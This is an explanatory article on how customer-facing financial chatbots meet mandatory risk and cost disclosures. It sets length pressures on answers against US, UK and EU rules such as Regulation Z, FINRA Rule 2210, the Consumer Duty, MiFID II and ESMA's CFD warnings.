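# Mandatory risk disclosures and short answers in customer-facing financial chatbots

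## What a financial chatbot must say, and why its answers are short

A financial chatbot is a program that a bank, lender, broker or investment platform puts in its app or on its website to answer customers in everyday language. Most countries legally require these firms to tell customers certain facts about their products, such as what a loan costs or that an investment can lose money. Lawmakers wrote many of those rules with contracts, advertisements and web pages in mind, which have room for these disclosures. A chat window has less room, and firms often set up their chatbots to answer in a sentence or two.

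In an invented but ordinary exchange, a customer of an investment platform has £5,000 in a savings account and asks the platform's assistant to say in one line whether a global share fund would do better. The assistant replies that the fund has returned about 8% a year over the past ten years, roughly twice the savings rate. The reply is one line, as requested, and its figures may well be right, but it leaves out the risk of loss. Sixteen more words would have covered that risk: "The fund can fall in value and you could get back less than you put in."

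### Required disclosures and other caveats

Those sixteen words are a required disclosure if a law or rule obliges the platform to give them to the customer. The term covers any such mandatory statement about risk, cost, conflict of interest or uncertainty. The obligation usually applies only when a message contains a trigger, meaning specific wording or an act such as quoting a monthly payment or recommending a fund. Triggers and the duties they create vary by country and product. In the exchange above, the 8% figure is the likely trigger. If the assistant had only explained where to find the fund's page, the platform would probably have owed no risk warning in the chat.

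The broader term "caveat" covers any qualification of an answer, whether or not a rule requires it. Technology companies add many voluntarily. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced a feature that connects bank accounts to the chatbot, includes the line that ChatGPT "is not a replacement for professional financial advice". In *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026), Anthropic tells users of a similar feature that it isn't designed to give investment advice, that Claude can make mistakes, and that they should check important figures with their bank. OpenAI also holds its answers to a voluntary standard, under which a helpful reply should be clear about uncertainty, its assumptions and when it needs more information.

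Some laws require a notice that the customer is talking to an AI, but this notice doesn't cover the risks of the product. A customer can know that a machine wrote "8% a year" without knowing that the fund can lose value.

The generic line "this is not financial advice" describes the legal status of an answer, and may describe it incorrectly, but names no risk or fee. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the UK's conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, explains that the boundary of regulation in the UK depends on what a firm does, whatever technology it uses. A personal recommendation is still a personal recommendation when a disclaimer follows it. An assistant with room for only one caveat should state the risk of loss instead of this line.

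### Three kinds of assistant

The oldest kind of financial chatbot is the scripted menu. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes rule-based chatbots that follow a decision tree or match keywords and then return a preset reply. Staff write every reply in advance, so a compliance officer can approve the wording and attach the risk statement once. If a reply lacks the statement, every customer who gets that reply misses it, but anyone who reads through the script will find the gap. Scripted chatbots are also rigid. The CFPB collected complaints from people stuck in loops of the same few answers, and warned that a scripted system may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words.

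The second kind of chatbot uses a language model, a program that generates text by predicting what should come next, to answer questions from the firm's own documents. When a customer asks a question, software searches the product pages, fee schedules and terms for matching passages and passes them to the model along with the question. The model then writes a new reply, which nobody has approved. The reply can lack a risk warning because the search missed the passage that contains it, or because the model left it out while condensing several paragraphs into one line. A slightly different wording of the same question can also produce a different answer, so the warning may appear in some replies and not in others.

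A firm is responsible for its chatbot's answers. The CFPB holds that chatbots must comply with federal consumer financial law, just like the processes they replace, and that firms may be liable when they don't. Mills takes the same position for the UK, including when the firm relies on another company's model.

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the third kind. All three can now analyse a user's own spending or account data, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*. They fall largely outside financial regulation because, according to Mills, they influence decisions "without clearly undertaking regulated activities". The company behind the assistant is responsible for it under general consumer law, which may sometimes provide redress. Users can't use the formal routes to redress open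 to customers of regulated firms, and only about two in five people surveyed for the review correctly identified what protection they would have.

It is harder to tell who is responsible when a bank offers its service through another company's assistant. Mills suggests that the bank would be liable if the assistant is in the bank's own app. If the customer starts in a general AI app, the financial provider might be liable, and the AI company might be responsible for its part as intermediary. If customers use their own software agent, they might be responsible for the choice of provider, and the provider for the product. None of this is settled law. For now, a bank can break a rule by leaving out a risk warning, while the same omission by ChatGPT, when it isn't answering for a financial firm, usually makes for a poor answer but doesn't break a rule.

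### How many people use them

JD Power's *AI-Powered Virtual Assistants Struggle with Complex Tasks* (2026) reports that 28% of national bank and credit card app customers use banks' own assistants, which is the best current US figure. The consumer research company's studies covered 18,028 customers and ran from January to March 2026. Many more people have tried a banking chatbot at some point. In a 2025 US survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 37% of respondents had never interacted with one, which leaves about 63% who may have.

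An older, often repeated figure comes from the CFPB, which reported that over 98 million people, about 37% of the US population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Deloitte's 37% matches this only by coincidence and measures the opposite. The CFPB also cited a projection of 110.9 million users by 2026, but that forecast dates from when much of the industry still ran scripted bots, so it shouldn't be treated as a current count.

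Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found AI-powered customer support at 74% of surveyed firms, making it the most common customer-facing use of AI. The share was 82% among fintech companies and 67% among incumbents. These figures appear to include pilots, so fewer firms probably have an assistant in full service.

General-purpose assistants may already handle more money questions than banks' own assistants. OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT such questions. In the UK, Mills estimates that 16% of adults, about 9 million people, ask general-purpose AI about money. (A chart in the review applies the 16% only to the 92% of adults who had done some financial task, so the figure for all adults would be nearer 15%.) In a TD Bank survey of over 2,500 consumers, reported by CX Dive (2026), 55% said they used AI to help with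 financial decisions, up from 10% a year earlier. Differences in how the bank worded the question each year probably explain some of that jump, but the direction fits the other figures.

UK consumers use AI more for financial products where risk warnings are important. Among people who had shopped for or used each product in the past year, Mills found that 45% used AI for debt advice, 34% for investing and 29% for pensions, compared with 8% for car insurance. The debt figure comes from about a hundred people, because only 2% of the 5,026 respondents had sought such advice. The investing figure is more reliable because it comes from about five hundred.

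Customers trust their bank more than general AI tools. Deloitte surveyed almost 2,600 US bank customers in 2026 and found that 46% trusted the accuracy of generative AI's banking recommendations, while 79% trusted information on their own bank's website. Customers may well extend that trust to a chatbot on the bank's website, even though no member of staff wrote its answers.

### What sets the length of an answer

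A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. The model adds one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the answer or the surrounding software stops it.

The firm's most direct control is the system prompt, the standing instructions that it gives the model before the customer writes anything. The model receives a line such as "answer in no more than two sentences" along with the customer's question and bases its answer on both. The model then determines what to leave out, unless the firm has also written an instruction like "whenever you quote a past return, state the risk of loss". The two instructions can conflict, so a firm that writes both has to test which one the model follows.

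A token limit is a cruder method, in which the software cuts the answer off at a maximum the firm sets, say 80 tokens. The model normally has no information about the limit, so it doesn't adjust its answer to fit. Models usually put caveats last, a habit learned from human writing, so an answer that is cut off tends to lose the caveat and keep the claim it was meant to qualify.

Training sets a model's default answer length. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. If those favour brevity, the model gives shorter answers in every context. A bank that buys access to the model inherits this default, which can change without any action by the bank because, as Mills notes, AI models are updated continuously rather than on fixed release cycles. An assistant that included the risk sentence in March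 may omit it in June, even with the same system prompt.

A chatbot can also answer financial questions at length, and a long answer can still omit caveats. OpenAI published a sample reply of about 400 words, under six numbered headings, to a user who wanted to save a little more over the next few months. The reply recommends a separate high-yield savings account and contains no caveat about professional advice.

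### Where the pressure to be brief comes from

Length pressure is anything that pushes a chatbot towards shorter answers. It comes from instructions, token limits and training. The reasons for using these are mostly commercial or practical, and some are much sounder than others.

Cost is the weakest reason for short answers. Model suppliers charge by the token, so a shorter answer is cheaper, but the sums are tiny. At $15 per million output tokens, the sixteen-word risk sentence, which is about 20 tokens, would cost $0.0003. The CFPB cites reports that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per interaction compared with a human agent, over two thousand times as much. Bank of America's assistant Erica, introduced in 2018, had passed 1 billion interactions by October 2022. Adding the sentence to every one of them would have cost around $300,000 at that price. A large bank can afford this, and very few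 of those interactions would have called for a risk warning.

Screen space is a more serious constraint. The CFPB records that Capital One launched its assistant Eno in 2017 as a text-message service. A single standard text message holds 160 characters, and the risk sentence takes up 71 of them, nearly half.

Spoken answers need to be even shorter, because a listener can't skim. U.S. Bank's Smart Assistant, launched in 2020, responds mainly to voice. At about 150 words a minute, the risk sentence takes six or seven seconds to say, which most people would sit through, but OpenAI's 400-word savings plan would take over two and a half minutes. Korean banks are trying a way around this. 류 (2026), in *은행 AI 상담, 전화·화면으로…'멀티모달 금융창구' 경쟁*, describes their AI services moving from text chat to voice combined with the phone's screen, so the system can show the relevant page during a call. That would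 allow layered disclosure, giving the key point first and the rest behind a link, a tap or a later message.

Firms also track satisfaction scores and how many customers abandon a chat partway through. PYMNTS's *72% of Consumers Say Personalization Shapes Where They Bank* credits the online lender SoFi with halving chat abandonment and reports that Bank of America links Erica to record satisfaction. These figures don't establish that shorter answers are better. JD Power found that overall satisfaction among users of virtual assistants was 736 on a 1,000-point scale, 18 points above non-users, and that satisfaction with the assistants was higher among people who found them more comprehensive. That result doesn't favour long answers either, because "comprehensive" there means the range of tasks an assistant can handle.

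Customers also often ask for short answers, and companies encourage them. Anthropic promises "straight answers" about money, though it links the phrase to having no advertising and no loans or credit cards of its own, so a straight answer could be any length. A request for one line is good evidence of what a customer wants to read, but weaker evidence that the customer already knows the fund can lose money. Whether such a request releases the firm from disclosing that risk depends on the rule.

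### When a shorter answer breaks a duty

Suppose the investment platform's assistant gives a long answer that greets the customer, explains what a share fund is, quotes the 8%, states the risk of loss and the annual fee, mentions that it is an AI and ends with "this is not financial advice". An editor could probably delete the greeting, the explanation and the last line without breaching any duty. The AI notice could move to the top of the chat, where the customer sees it once. If the editor deletes the risk of loss but keeps the 8%, the platform may be in breach. Deleting both is often safe, because an answer that only links to the fund's page may no longer contain anything that triggers a disclosure.

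Shortening an answer breaks a duty when the answer keeps content that triggers a disclosure but drops the disclosure, or moves it to a place where it no longer satisfies the rule. Shortening removes only clutter when no trigger required the deleted text and the remaining answer isn't misleading. The hard cases are mostly about placement, because a warning one tap away may satisfy one rule but not another.

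Wording alone can't satisfy suitability, the duty to recommend only what fits the customer's aims, finances and tolerance for risk. If the customer needs the £5,000 for a house deposit next month, recommending a share fund is wrong with or without the sixteen words. In that case, keeping the conversation short causes harm before the recommendation is made, because the assistant doesn't ask what the money is for.

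The natural measure for disclosures is the omission rate, which is the share of answers triggering a required disclosure that lack an adequate one. If an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them trigger a disclosure and 30 of those lack an adequate one, the omission rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%. Dividing by all 1,000 answers would give 3%, and a firm could lower that figure without improving its disclosures if the assistant answered more questions that don't require one, such as questions about opening hours. Because there are so many answers to check, firms often use software for part of the work of deciding whether disclosures are adequate. A judge model is a language model that grades another model's answers. A guard model is a classifier that checks an answer before or after the firm sends it, though only a check beforehand can stop a faulty answer from reaching the customer.

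## Which disclosure duties a chat answer can trigger

Suppose a customer asks a US lender's chatbot what it would cost to borrow $10,000 over five years, and the chatbot replies, "About $212 a month." The figure is correct, since 60 payments of $212.47 pay off the loan at 10% interest. But the lender also deducts a $500 fee at the start, so the customer receives $9,500 and pays back $12,748. The fee raises the annual percentage rate (APR), the total cost of the credit expressed as a yearly rate, to about 12.2%.

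The fee matters when customers compare loans. A competitor that charges 11% and no fee would quote about $217 a month. Its loan is cheaper, despite the higher payment than the first lender's $212, because the customer receives the full $10,000. To receive $10,000 from the first lender, the customer would have to borrow $10,500 and pay about $223 a month.

Whether the four-word reply discloses enough depends on whether it counts as an advertisement and whether the customer reads or hears it.

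### Trigger terms in US credit advertising

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, contains the main US rules on disclosing the cost of consumer loans. It generally covers consumer credit of up to $73,400 in 2026, according to the CFPB's *Agencies Announce Dollar Thresholds for Applicability of Truth in Lending* (2025), so the $10,000 loan is well within the limit. The limit doesn't apply to mortgages or private student loans.

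For loans of a fixed sum, the advertising rules and their official commentary are in the CFPB's *§ 1026.24 Advertising*. Four kinds of statement trigger further disclosures:

- the amount or percentage of a downpayment
- the number of payments or the period of repayment
- the amount of any payment
- the amount of any finance charge, meaning interest and fees in dollars

An advertisement that contains any of these must also give the downpayment, if there is one, and the repayment terms over the full life of the loan. It must state the "annual percentage rate", using that term or the abbreviation APR, and say so if the rate can rise later.

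"About $212 a month" states the amount of a payment, so if the reply is an advertisement, the lender has to add the repayment period and the APR. This takes five more words: "About $212 a month for 60 months, 12.2% APR."

Small differences in wording decide whether the duty arises. "$25 weekly" and "30-year mortgage" both trigger it, while "monthly payments to suit your needs" doesn't. A figure the reader can easily work out counts too. The commentary's example is a $1,200 balance payable in 10 equal installments, which works out to $120 per payment. A chatbot that answered "$12,748 in total, over 60 months" would therefore trigger the same disclosures as one that quoted the monthly payment.

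Stating the APR alone doesn't trigger further disclosures. The answer "12.2% APR" is shorter than "About $212 a month" and needs nothing added, unless the rate can rise. Answering only "10%" would violate a separate requirement that an advertisement stating a rate of finance charge state it as an APR. The lender may show the 10% next to the 12.2%, but not more conspicuously.

These rules therefore give a firm that wants short answers a reason to make them vague, although they don't penalize brevity itself. The answer "We offer monthly payments to suit your needs" complies without an APR but gives the customer almost no information.

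Credit cards have their own list of trigger terms, and the CFPB extends it to terms that an advertisement states "affirmatively or negatively". So "no annual fee" can trigger disclosures for a card, although "no closing costs" doesn't trigger them for a fixed-sum loan. A firm that offers both products can't use the same list of trigger words for its whole chatbot.

The required terms must be clear and conspicuous, but for most loans the CFPB prescribes no type size or position. Its commentary allows a merchandise tag to split the credit terms between its two sides if the customer can access both. An electronic advertisement may also put the terms in a table and link to it from the triggering term. A chat answer of "About $212 a month" can therefore comply if it links directly to a table covering a representative range of loan amounts.

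The rules for mortgage advertising are stricter when the rate or payment will change during the loan. The advertisement must normally show the later rates and payments close to the initial ones and equally prominently, and a footnote doesn't count as close. An electronic advertisement can still comply by using the table and link. The CFPB takes a similar approach to savings accounts. An advertisement that quotes an annual percentage yield or a bonus must give more information, but it may do so through a link. US rules on advertising bank products suit layered disclosure well in this respect.

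### Whether a reply to one customer is an advertisement

Regulation Z defines an advertisement as a commercial message in any medium that directly or indirectly promotes a credit transaction. That definition alone would cover most of what a lender's chatbot writes about new loans, but the commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1026.2 Definitions and rules of construction* excludes "direct personal contacts", such as "cost estimates for individual consumers" and communications about negotiating a specific transaction.

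The customer in the example gave an amount and a term, and the chatbot calculated the payment. On any ordinary reading, that is a cost estimate for an individual consumer, so the reply probably isn't an advertisement and the lender probably doesn't have to disclose the APR at that point.

There is some room for doubt. Whoever wrote "direct personal contacts" presumably had a loan officer in mind, and a program that sends the same sentence to everyone who asks about $10,000 looks more like a leaflet. On the other hand, the examples in the commentary depend on what the message is about, and a person's having written it doesn't appear to be a condition. That favours the lender. The exclusion becomes harder to rely on as the exchange becomes less personal:

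- If the chat window opens with "Borrow $10,000 for about $212 a month" for every visitor, the line is an advertisement.
- If a customer asks only whether the bank offers personal loans, and the chatbot volunteers the $212 example, the figure isn't an estimate for that customer. A lender should assume that it is advertising.
- If the customer supplies the amount and the term, the exclusion for individual cost estimates probably applies.
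- If the customer asks about the payment on a loan they already have, the reply is about an existing account, which the commentary also excludes.

A chatbot can move from one of these situations to another within a few messages, and the model cannot reliably detect the change. It would be simpler for a lender to add the five words "for 60 months, 12.2% APR" every time, which would avoid arguments about the definition.

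The advertising rules also apply to companies that don't lend, and the CFPB gives home builders and merchants as examples. The rules could therefore cover a general-purpose assistant that promoted a particular lender's loans for money. The Truth in Lending Act protects the owner of the medium in which an advertisement appears from civil liability, but it is an open question whether an AI company that generates the advertisement's wording counts as only the medium's owner.

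### The same answer spoken aloud

The rule for spoken answers is nearly the reverse. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.26 Use of annual percentage rate in oral disclosures*, a lender that orally answers a consumer's question about the cost of a fixed-sum loan must state the APR and no other cost figure, except that it may also state a simple annual or periodic rate applied to the unpaid balance. A voice assistant that answered "about $212 a month" would omit the required APR and give a figure that the rule generally doesn't allow.

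The correct spoken answer, "12.2% APR," is even shorter. The lender may add other cost information only if it can't determine the APR in advance, and then it must give the APR of a comparable sample loan. Lenders often don't know a customer's rate before a credit check, so many voice assistants could say something like "A typical loan of that size is 12.2% APR, about $212 a month."

This rule has no exclusion for individual estimates because it deals only with individual questions. But under the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.26*, it applies only if the lender chooses to answer orally, which the lender is not required to do. A voice assistant may decline to answer aloud and send the terms to the customer's screen instead.

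The same four-word answer to the same customer is therefore probably lawful when typed but probably unlawful when spoken. This is uncertain partly because the rule doesn't mention synthetic speech, though its wording doesn't exclude it. Also, a customer who asks "What would my monthly payment be?" may not be asking about the cost of credit, in which case a payment is the natural answer. A firm that adds a voice to its text chatbot without changing the system prompt could still create a breach that its earlier tests weren't designed to detect.

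### What the lender must give before the customer signs

The lender does eventually have to tell the customer the full cost of the loan. The CFPB's *§ 1026.17 General disclosure requirements* obliges the lender to give written disclosures before consummation, which is when the customer becomes legally bound. The lender must group these disclosures together, keep them separate from everything else and provide them in a form the customer can keep. The terms "finance charge" and "annual percentage rate" must stand out from nearly all the other disclosures. For the example loan, the finance charge is $3,248, which is $2,748 in interest plus the $500 fee.

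A chat reply about the likely cost of a loan doesn't have to contain any of these disclosures. But if the customer can complete the loan inside the chat, the lender has to deliver all of them there, and showing them briefly on the screen isn't enough. A series of short messages mixed with conversation would probably fail, because the disclosures would be neither grouped together nor separate from the rest of the chat. An attached document would work better, if the customer has given the consent that US law requires for electronic delivery.

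The best argument for keeping an early answer short is that the customer will see the 12.2% in these later disclosures before signing anything. The argument is weaker if the customer has already rejected the competitor's loan at $217, since the written disclosures for one loan don't mention the other.

Recent reform in this area has mostly concerned mortgages. *CFPB seeks input on mortgage disclosures and TRID rules* (Wolak, 2026) reported in July that the CFPB had asked for views on whether the disclosures for home loans, refinancing and reverse mortgages raise costs and limit access. This request for information doesn't change any rules, and it doesn't cover unsecured personal loans.

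### Unfair, deceptive or abusive answers

A reply that is not covered by Regulation Z is still subject to the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive acts and practices in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The ban has no trigger terms and does not prescribe the content or timing of disclosures. It covers any statement or omission by a firm that offers consumers a financial product.

Under the established test, a practice is deceptive if it misleads or is likely to mislead the consumer, the consumer's interpretation is reasonable, and the matter is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. A customer who asks what a loan costs and reads "About $212 a month" could reasonably assume there is no other charge, and a $500 fee would affect many people's choice. So there is a credible argument that the answer is deceptive by omission, even though the number is correct. The argument is much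 weaker if the customer asked only for the monthly payment.

The lender can't safely rely on the written disclosures to correct any misunderstanding, because US regulators have long held that later disclosures don't necessarily cure a misleading first impression.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term, or takes unreasonable advantage of the consumer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests or reasonable reliance on the firm. A lender that instructed its chatbot never to mention a fee would be more exposed to a claim of abusiveness than one whose chatbot merely left it out.

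The meaning of "abusive" may soon change. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a 2023 policy statement on how it identifies abusive practices and dozens of other guidance documents (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). It has since been considering a rule, which the law firm Covington's *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits The CFPB in 2026* (2026) describes as focused on defining abusiveness. *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) gives November 2026 as the expected date of the first preparatory step. A new rule could narrow or clarify the statutory definitions, but only Congress can repeal them.

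### Answers from US brokers

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, regulates brokers' written messages to the public under its Rule 2210, whether an employee or an AI writes them.

FINRA's *Communications with the Public* lists three categories of written communication: correspondence, retail communications and institutional communications. A message is correspondence if it goes to 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30-day period and a retail communication if it goes to more, according to *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*, by the law firm RumbergerKirk. RumbergerKirk expects a one-to-one exchange with a chatbot to be correspondence and a standard reply to a common question to be a retail communication.

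A message's category determines who must check it and when. A principal, a senior employee with a supervisory licence, must approve most retail communications before the broker uses them. Retail communications that neither recommend nor promote anything are exempt from this approval, and FINRA gives general market commentary and factual explanations of retirement accounts as examples. Brokers must also supervise correspondence, but they don't have to review every message before sending it.

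The line is hard to apply to a language model, which writes each reply afresh but may write nearly the same reply many times. Shortening a chatbot's answers probably makes this harder, because shorter answers more closely resemble standard replies that a principal should have approved. Two 300-word answers to the same question will differ in many places, while a short answer such as "The fund returned 8% a year over ten years" is likely to be almost identical for hundreds of customers.

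Rule 2210's content standards apply in either case. A message must be fair and balanced and must not omit a material fact or qualification if the omission would make it misleading. A broker may put information in a legend or footnote only where that wouldn't inhibit an investor's understanding. A permanent line of small text under the chat window is a kind of legend, and "Investing involves risk" there is unlikely to balance a statement that a fund has earned twice the savings rate.

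Brokers can rely on links less than lenders can under Regulation Z. A broker may link to further explanation only if the message containing the link is itself fair and balanced, and FINRA states explicitly that linked text can't correct a message that is misleading on its face. Where practicable, the link or the text introducing it should also tell the reader what the linked page contains. In a chat about emerging-market shares, for example, a balanced sentence could link to a page on the risks, but that link wouldn't make an unbalanced sentence compliant.

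Quoting a mutual fund's performance also triggers disclosure duties, in correspondence as well as in retail communications. The broker must disclose, among other things, the fund's total annual operating expense ratio before any fee waivers. If the broker also quotes the lower ratio that customers currently pay, it must say whether the waiver is voluntary or contractual and how long any obligation to maintain it lasts. A chat answer such as "8% a year, with fees of only 0.2%" could therefore need three or four more facts.

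Regulation Best Interest, the Securities and Exchange Commission's conduct standard for brokers, applies when a broker recommends securities or an investment strategy to a retail customer. FINRA confirms that this includes recommendations made using AI. Before or at the time of the recommendation, the broker must provide "full and fair" written disclosure of all material facts about the relationship and about conflicts of interest associated with the recommendation. These facts include that the firm is acting as a broker, the fees that apply to the customer, and any material limits on what it recommends. Separate obligations, close to what most countries call suitability, govern whether the recommendation is right for the customer.

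Brokers usually give most of these facts in documents at account opening, so a chat reply doesn't need to repeat them. But it can be hard to tell when a chatbot has made a recommendation. If a customer asks, "Should I move my savings into this fund?" and the chatbot answers "Yes", that answer probably triggers the whole obligation. The broker can rely on an earlier document only if it covers the particular conflict. If the broker earns more from this fund than from others and hasn't yet told the customer, it must disclose this before or with the "Yes".

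### The United Kingdom

The Financial Conduct Authority's rules require an investment firm's communications with its clients to be fair, clear and not misleading. This applies to both promotions and ordinary messages, so whether a reply to one person is an advertisement matters much less. The accompanying guidance lets firms take account of the medium and of what the message is meant to convey, so a chat answer can give somewhat less detail, but it still must not mislead.

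A communication to retail clients that mentions a potential benefit of an investment must also give a fair and prominent indication of the relevant risks. For most investment business, the risk text must be at least as large as the main text, and the layout must make it prominent. This rules out a pale, smaller line below the chat bubble, and almost certainly a warning that appears only after a tap.

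An answer that gives past returns must meet further conditions. The figures must normally cover at least the preceding five years, or the investment's whole life if that is shorter, and the firm must state the period and the source. It must also warn prominently that the figures refer to the past and that past performance isn't a reliable indicator of future results. In the earlier £5,000 exchange, the sixteen words about getting back less than you put in would have covered the risk of loss but not the warning about past performance.

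Past performance also must not be the most prominent feature of the communication. In an answer that consists only of "8% a year over the past ten years", it is almost the only feature. A web page can put performance below a description of the fund and its risks, but a one-line answer has no room for that description. A chatbot asked about returns could instead start with the risk, or explain that returns vary and link to a page with the full record.

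The Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 for products on sale, adds a broader requirement called the consumer understanding outcome. A firm's communications must meet customers' information needs, be likely to be understood, and equip customers to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. The duty applies throughout the customer's relationship with the firm and does not prescribe specific wording. It also requires firms, where appropriate, to test whether customers understand their communications.

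If the loan in the example were a UK loan in pounds, "About £212 a month" could easily fail this standard, because the customer would understand the sentence and still choose the more expensive loan. A 400-word answer could also fail if it didn't mention the fee until the fifth paragraph. The Consumer Duty is the only set of rules here under which a firm can seriously argue that shortening an answer improved its compliance, though the firm would want evidence from real customers.

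The UK is also replacing the standard documents for funds, structured products and similar investments, which it calls consumer composite investments. The old key information document, inherited from the EU, had a fixed template. The FCA's final rules of December 2025 replace it with a product summary. The summary must still cover costs, risk and performance, but firms have much more freedom over its design. Firms could start using the new regime in April 2026 and must do so by June 2027. A chat reply doesn't count as a product summary under these rules, and a customer who buys through a chatbot must still receive the summary in time to use it.

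### The European Union

In the EU, Article 24 of MiFID II, the main directive on investment services, requires all information an investment firm addresses to clients to be fair, clear and not misleading. Marketing must be identifiable as marketing. The firm must also give clients appropriate information in good time, in practice before they commit, about its services, the investments, their risks and all costs.

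Article 44 of a 2017 delegated regulation sets out the detailed rules. The UK rules on balancing benefits with risks, on type size and on past performance come from this text, so the £5,000 exchange would have much the same faults in Dublin as in London. Article 44 also forbids a firm to disguise, diminish or obscure important statements or warnings. A model that condenses "you could lose all your money" into "returns may vary" has arguably done that, even though its answer still contains some warning of risk.

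The EU's retail investment strategy will amend these rules. The European Commission's May 2023 proposal included a requirement for warnings on particularly risky products. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on the package in December 2025. Member states will have a long time to put the changes into national law, so the pre-reform version of Article 24 still governs a chat answer given today.

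The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires credit advertisements to carry a clear and prominent warning with the words "Caution! Borrowing money costs money" or an equivalent. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

### Exact words, content and outcomes

Some disclosure duties prescribe exact words, some prescribe the content but not the wording, and some prescribe only an outcome. Many rules combine these. The table sorts the rules by what they mainly prescribe and shows how far a link can help meet them, which is often the practical question for a chatbot.

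| Duty | What it fixes | When it applies | Can a link carry it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU credit warning | Words, or an equivalent | In the advertisement | Unlikely, as it must be prominent |
| Regulation Z, loan advertising | Content, and the term "annual percentage rate" | In the advertisement | Yes, to a table of terms |
| Regulation Z, spoken answers | Content, normally the APR alone | In the answer | No |
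| Regulation Z, written disclosures | Content and layout | Before the customer is bound | Only to a version the customer can keep |
| Regulation Best Interest, disclosure | Content | Before or with a recommendation | Often, if the customer gets it in writing in time |
| UK and EU rules on investment risk | Content and prominence | Alongside any claimed benefit | Only for further detail |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | Mostly an outcome | In the message | Only for further detail |
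| US ban on deceptive practices | An outcome | At any time | Only if the answer isn't misleading without it |
| Consumer Duty | An outcome | At any time | If customers still understand what they need to |

Few disclosure duties prescribe exact wording, apart from short warnings for certain high-risk products. A model told to be concise might breach a wording requirement by paraphrasing. It could write "12.2% all-in", which an ordinary reader would understand but which omits the required term, "APR". Such failures are the easiest to prevent, because the firm's software can insert the required text, and the easiest to detect, because a simple search shows whether the words are there. The search would miss an error such as "10% APR", where the term is right but the number is wrong.

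When a rule specifies what must be disclosed, a short answer tends to omit some of the required items. For example, "About $212 a month for 60 months" contains only one of the two required additions but reads like a complete answer. A reviewer can check each item separately, but must first establish that the answer contained a trigger, and the customer's question may imply one.

Duties that require an outcome rather than specific wording are the hardest to reconcile with an instruction to be brief, because an answer may breach them without leaving out any required phrase. "About $212 a month" can be accurate and still mislead a customer, depending on the question, the product and sometimes what a competitor charges. To measure an omission rate for these duties, someone must first decide which facts the customer needed, and the rate is only as reliable as that decision.

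## How regulators treated earlier short formats

Regulators were fitting disclosures into small formats long before banks had chatbots. A radio advertisement may last thirty seconds, a search advertisement holds a line or two of text, and some social media sites hide everything after the first few lines of a post. Regulators responded by writing shorter warnings and letting firms move some information to a link or a phone number. They also told firms not to advertise some products in formats too small for their disclosures.

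### European loss warnings in three lengths

Contracts for difference (CFDs) are the clearest example of what a regulator gives up by shortening a warning. A CFD is a cash-settled bet on the price of something the customer doesn't own, such as a currency or a share. The customer deposits only part of the amount at stake, as little as 3.33% for major currencies, so a price movement of a few percent can wipe out the deposit.

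In May 2018 the EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2018), restricted the sale of CFDs to retail customers and prescribed a risk warning in two lengths. It added a third length that October. All three include the share of the provider's retail accounts that lost money over the previous 12 months, which the provider has to recalculate every three months. With an invented loss rate of 76%, they read as follows:

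- The full version, for web pages and for documents the customer can keep, has 53 words. It calls CFDs "complex instruments" with "a high risk of losing money rapidly due to leverage", gives the loss rate, and tells customers to consider whether they understand CFDs and can afford the risk.
- The abbreviated version, for other media, has 29 words. It begins "76% of retail investor accounts lose money when trading CFDs with this provider" and keeps the advice about affording the risk.
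- The shortest version has seven words: "76% of retail CFD accounts lose money."

The first shortened version dropped the explanation of why CFDs are dangerous and the suggestion that customers consider whether they understand them. The second also dropped the advice about affordability. ESMA kept the loss rate throughout, which was probably the right choice. A customer who reads that three in four accounts lose money can guess that the product is risky, but could not guess the loss rate from the phrase "complex instruments".

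ESMA added the seven-word version because some providers couldn't fit the abbreviated one into the character limits set by outside marketing companies (*Decision (EU) 2018/1636*, 2018). With a loss rate of 76% filled in, the abbreviated version is 167 characters long, seven more than a standard text message holds. A provider could use the seven-word version only where an outside company's limit left no room for a longer one, and had to include a direct link to its own page with the full warning so that customers would still see the advice about affordability.

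ESMA (2019) announced the last renewal of its temporary measures in April 2019. The renewal ran for three months from 1 May, and national regulators then adopted their own rules. In the UK, the FCA's *Restricting contract for difference products* set out its plan to make the measures permanent. The latest version of the FCA's *COBS 22.5 Restrictions on the retail marketing, distribution and sale*, dated June 2026, keeps the same three warning lengths. On a website or in an app, the warning must stay fixed at the top of the screen while the customer scrolls. A provider with no retail trades in the past year has no loss rate, so its shortest warning is "CFD-retail client accounts generally lose money."

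### UK warnings on high-risk investments

The FCA also prescribes full and short warnings for restricted mass market investments, which firms may advertise to the public subject to conditions. The warnings below come from the FCA's *COBS 4.12A Promotion of restricted mass market investments*, last updated in October 2025.

| Investment | Words, full | Words, short | Short version | What the cut removed |
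|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted shares and similar securities | 28 | 12 | "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all the money you invest" | The high-risk label and the likely lack of protection |
| Cryptoassets | 29 | 12 | The same | The same |
| Peer-to-peer loans | 33 | 8 | "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose money" | The high-risk label, the difficulty of getting money out and the likely lack of protection |
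| Long-term asset funds | 38 | 17 | High risk, so "only invest if you can wait to get your money back" | The possible wait of several years and the lack of protection against poor performance |

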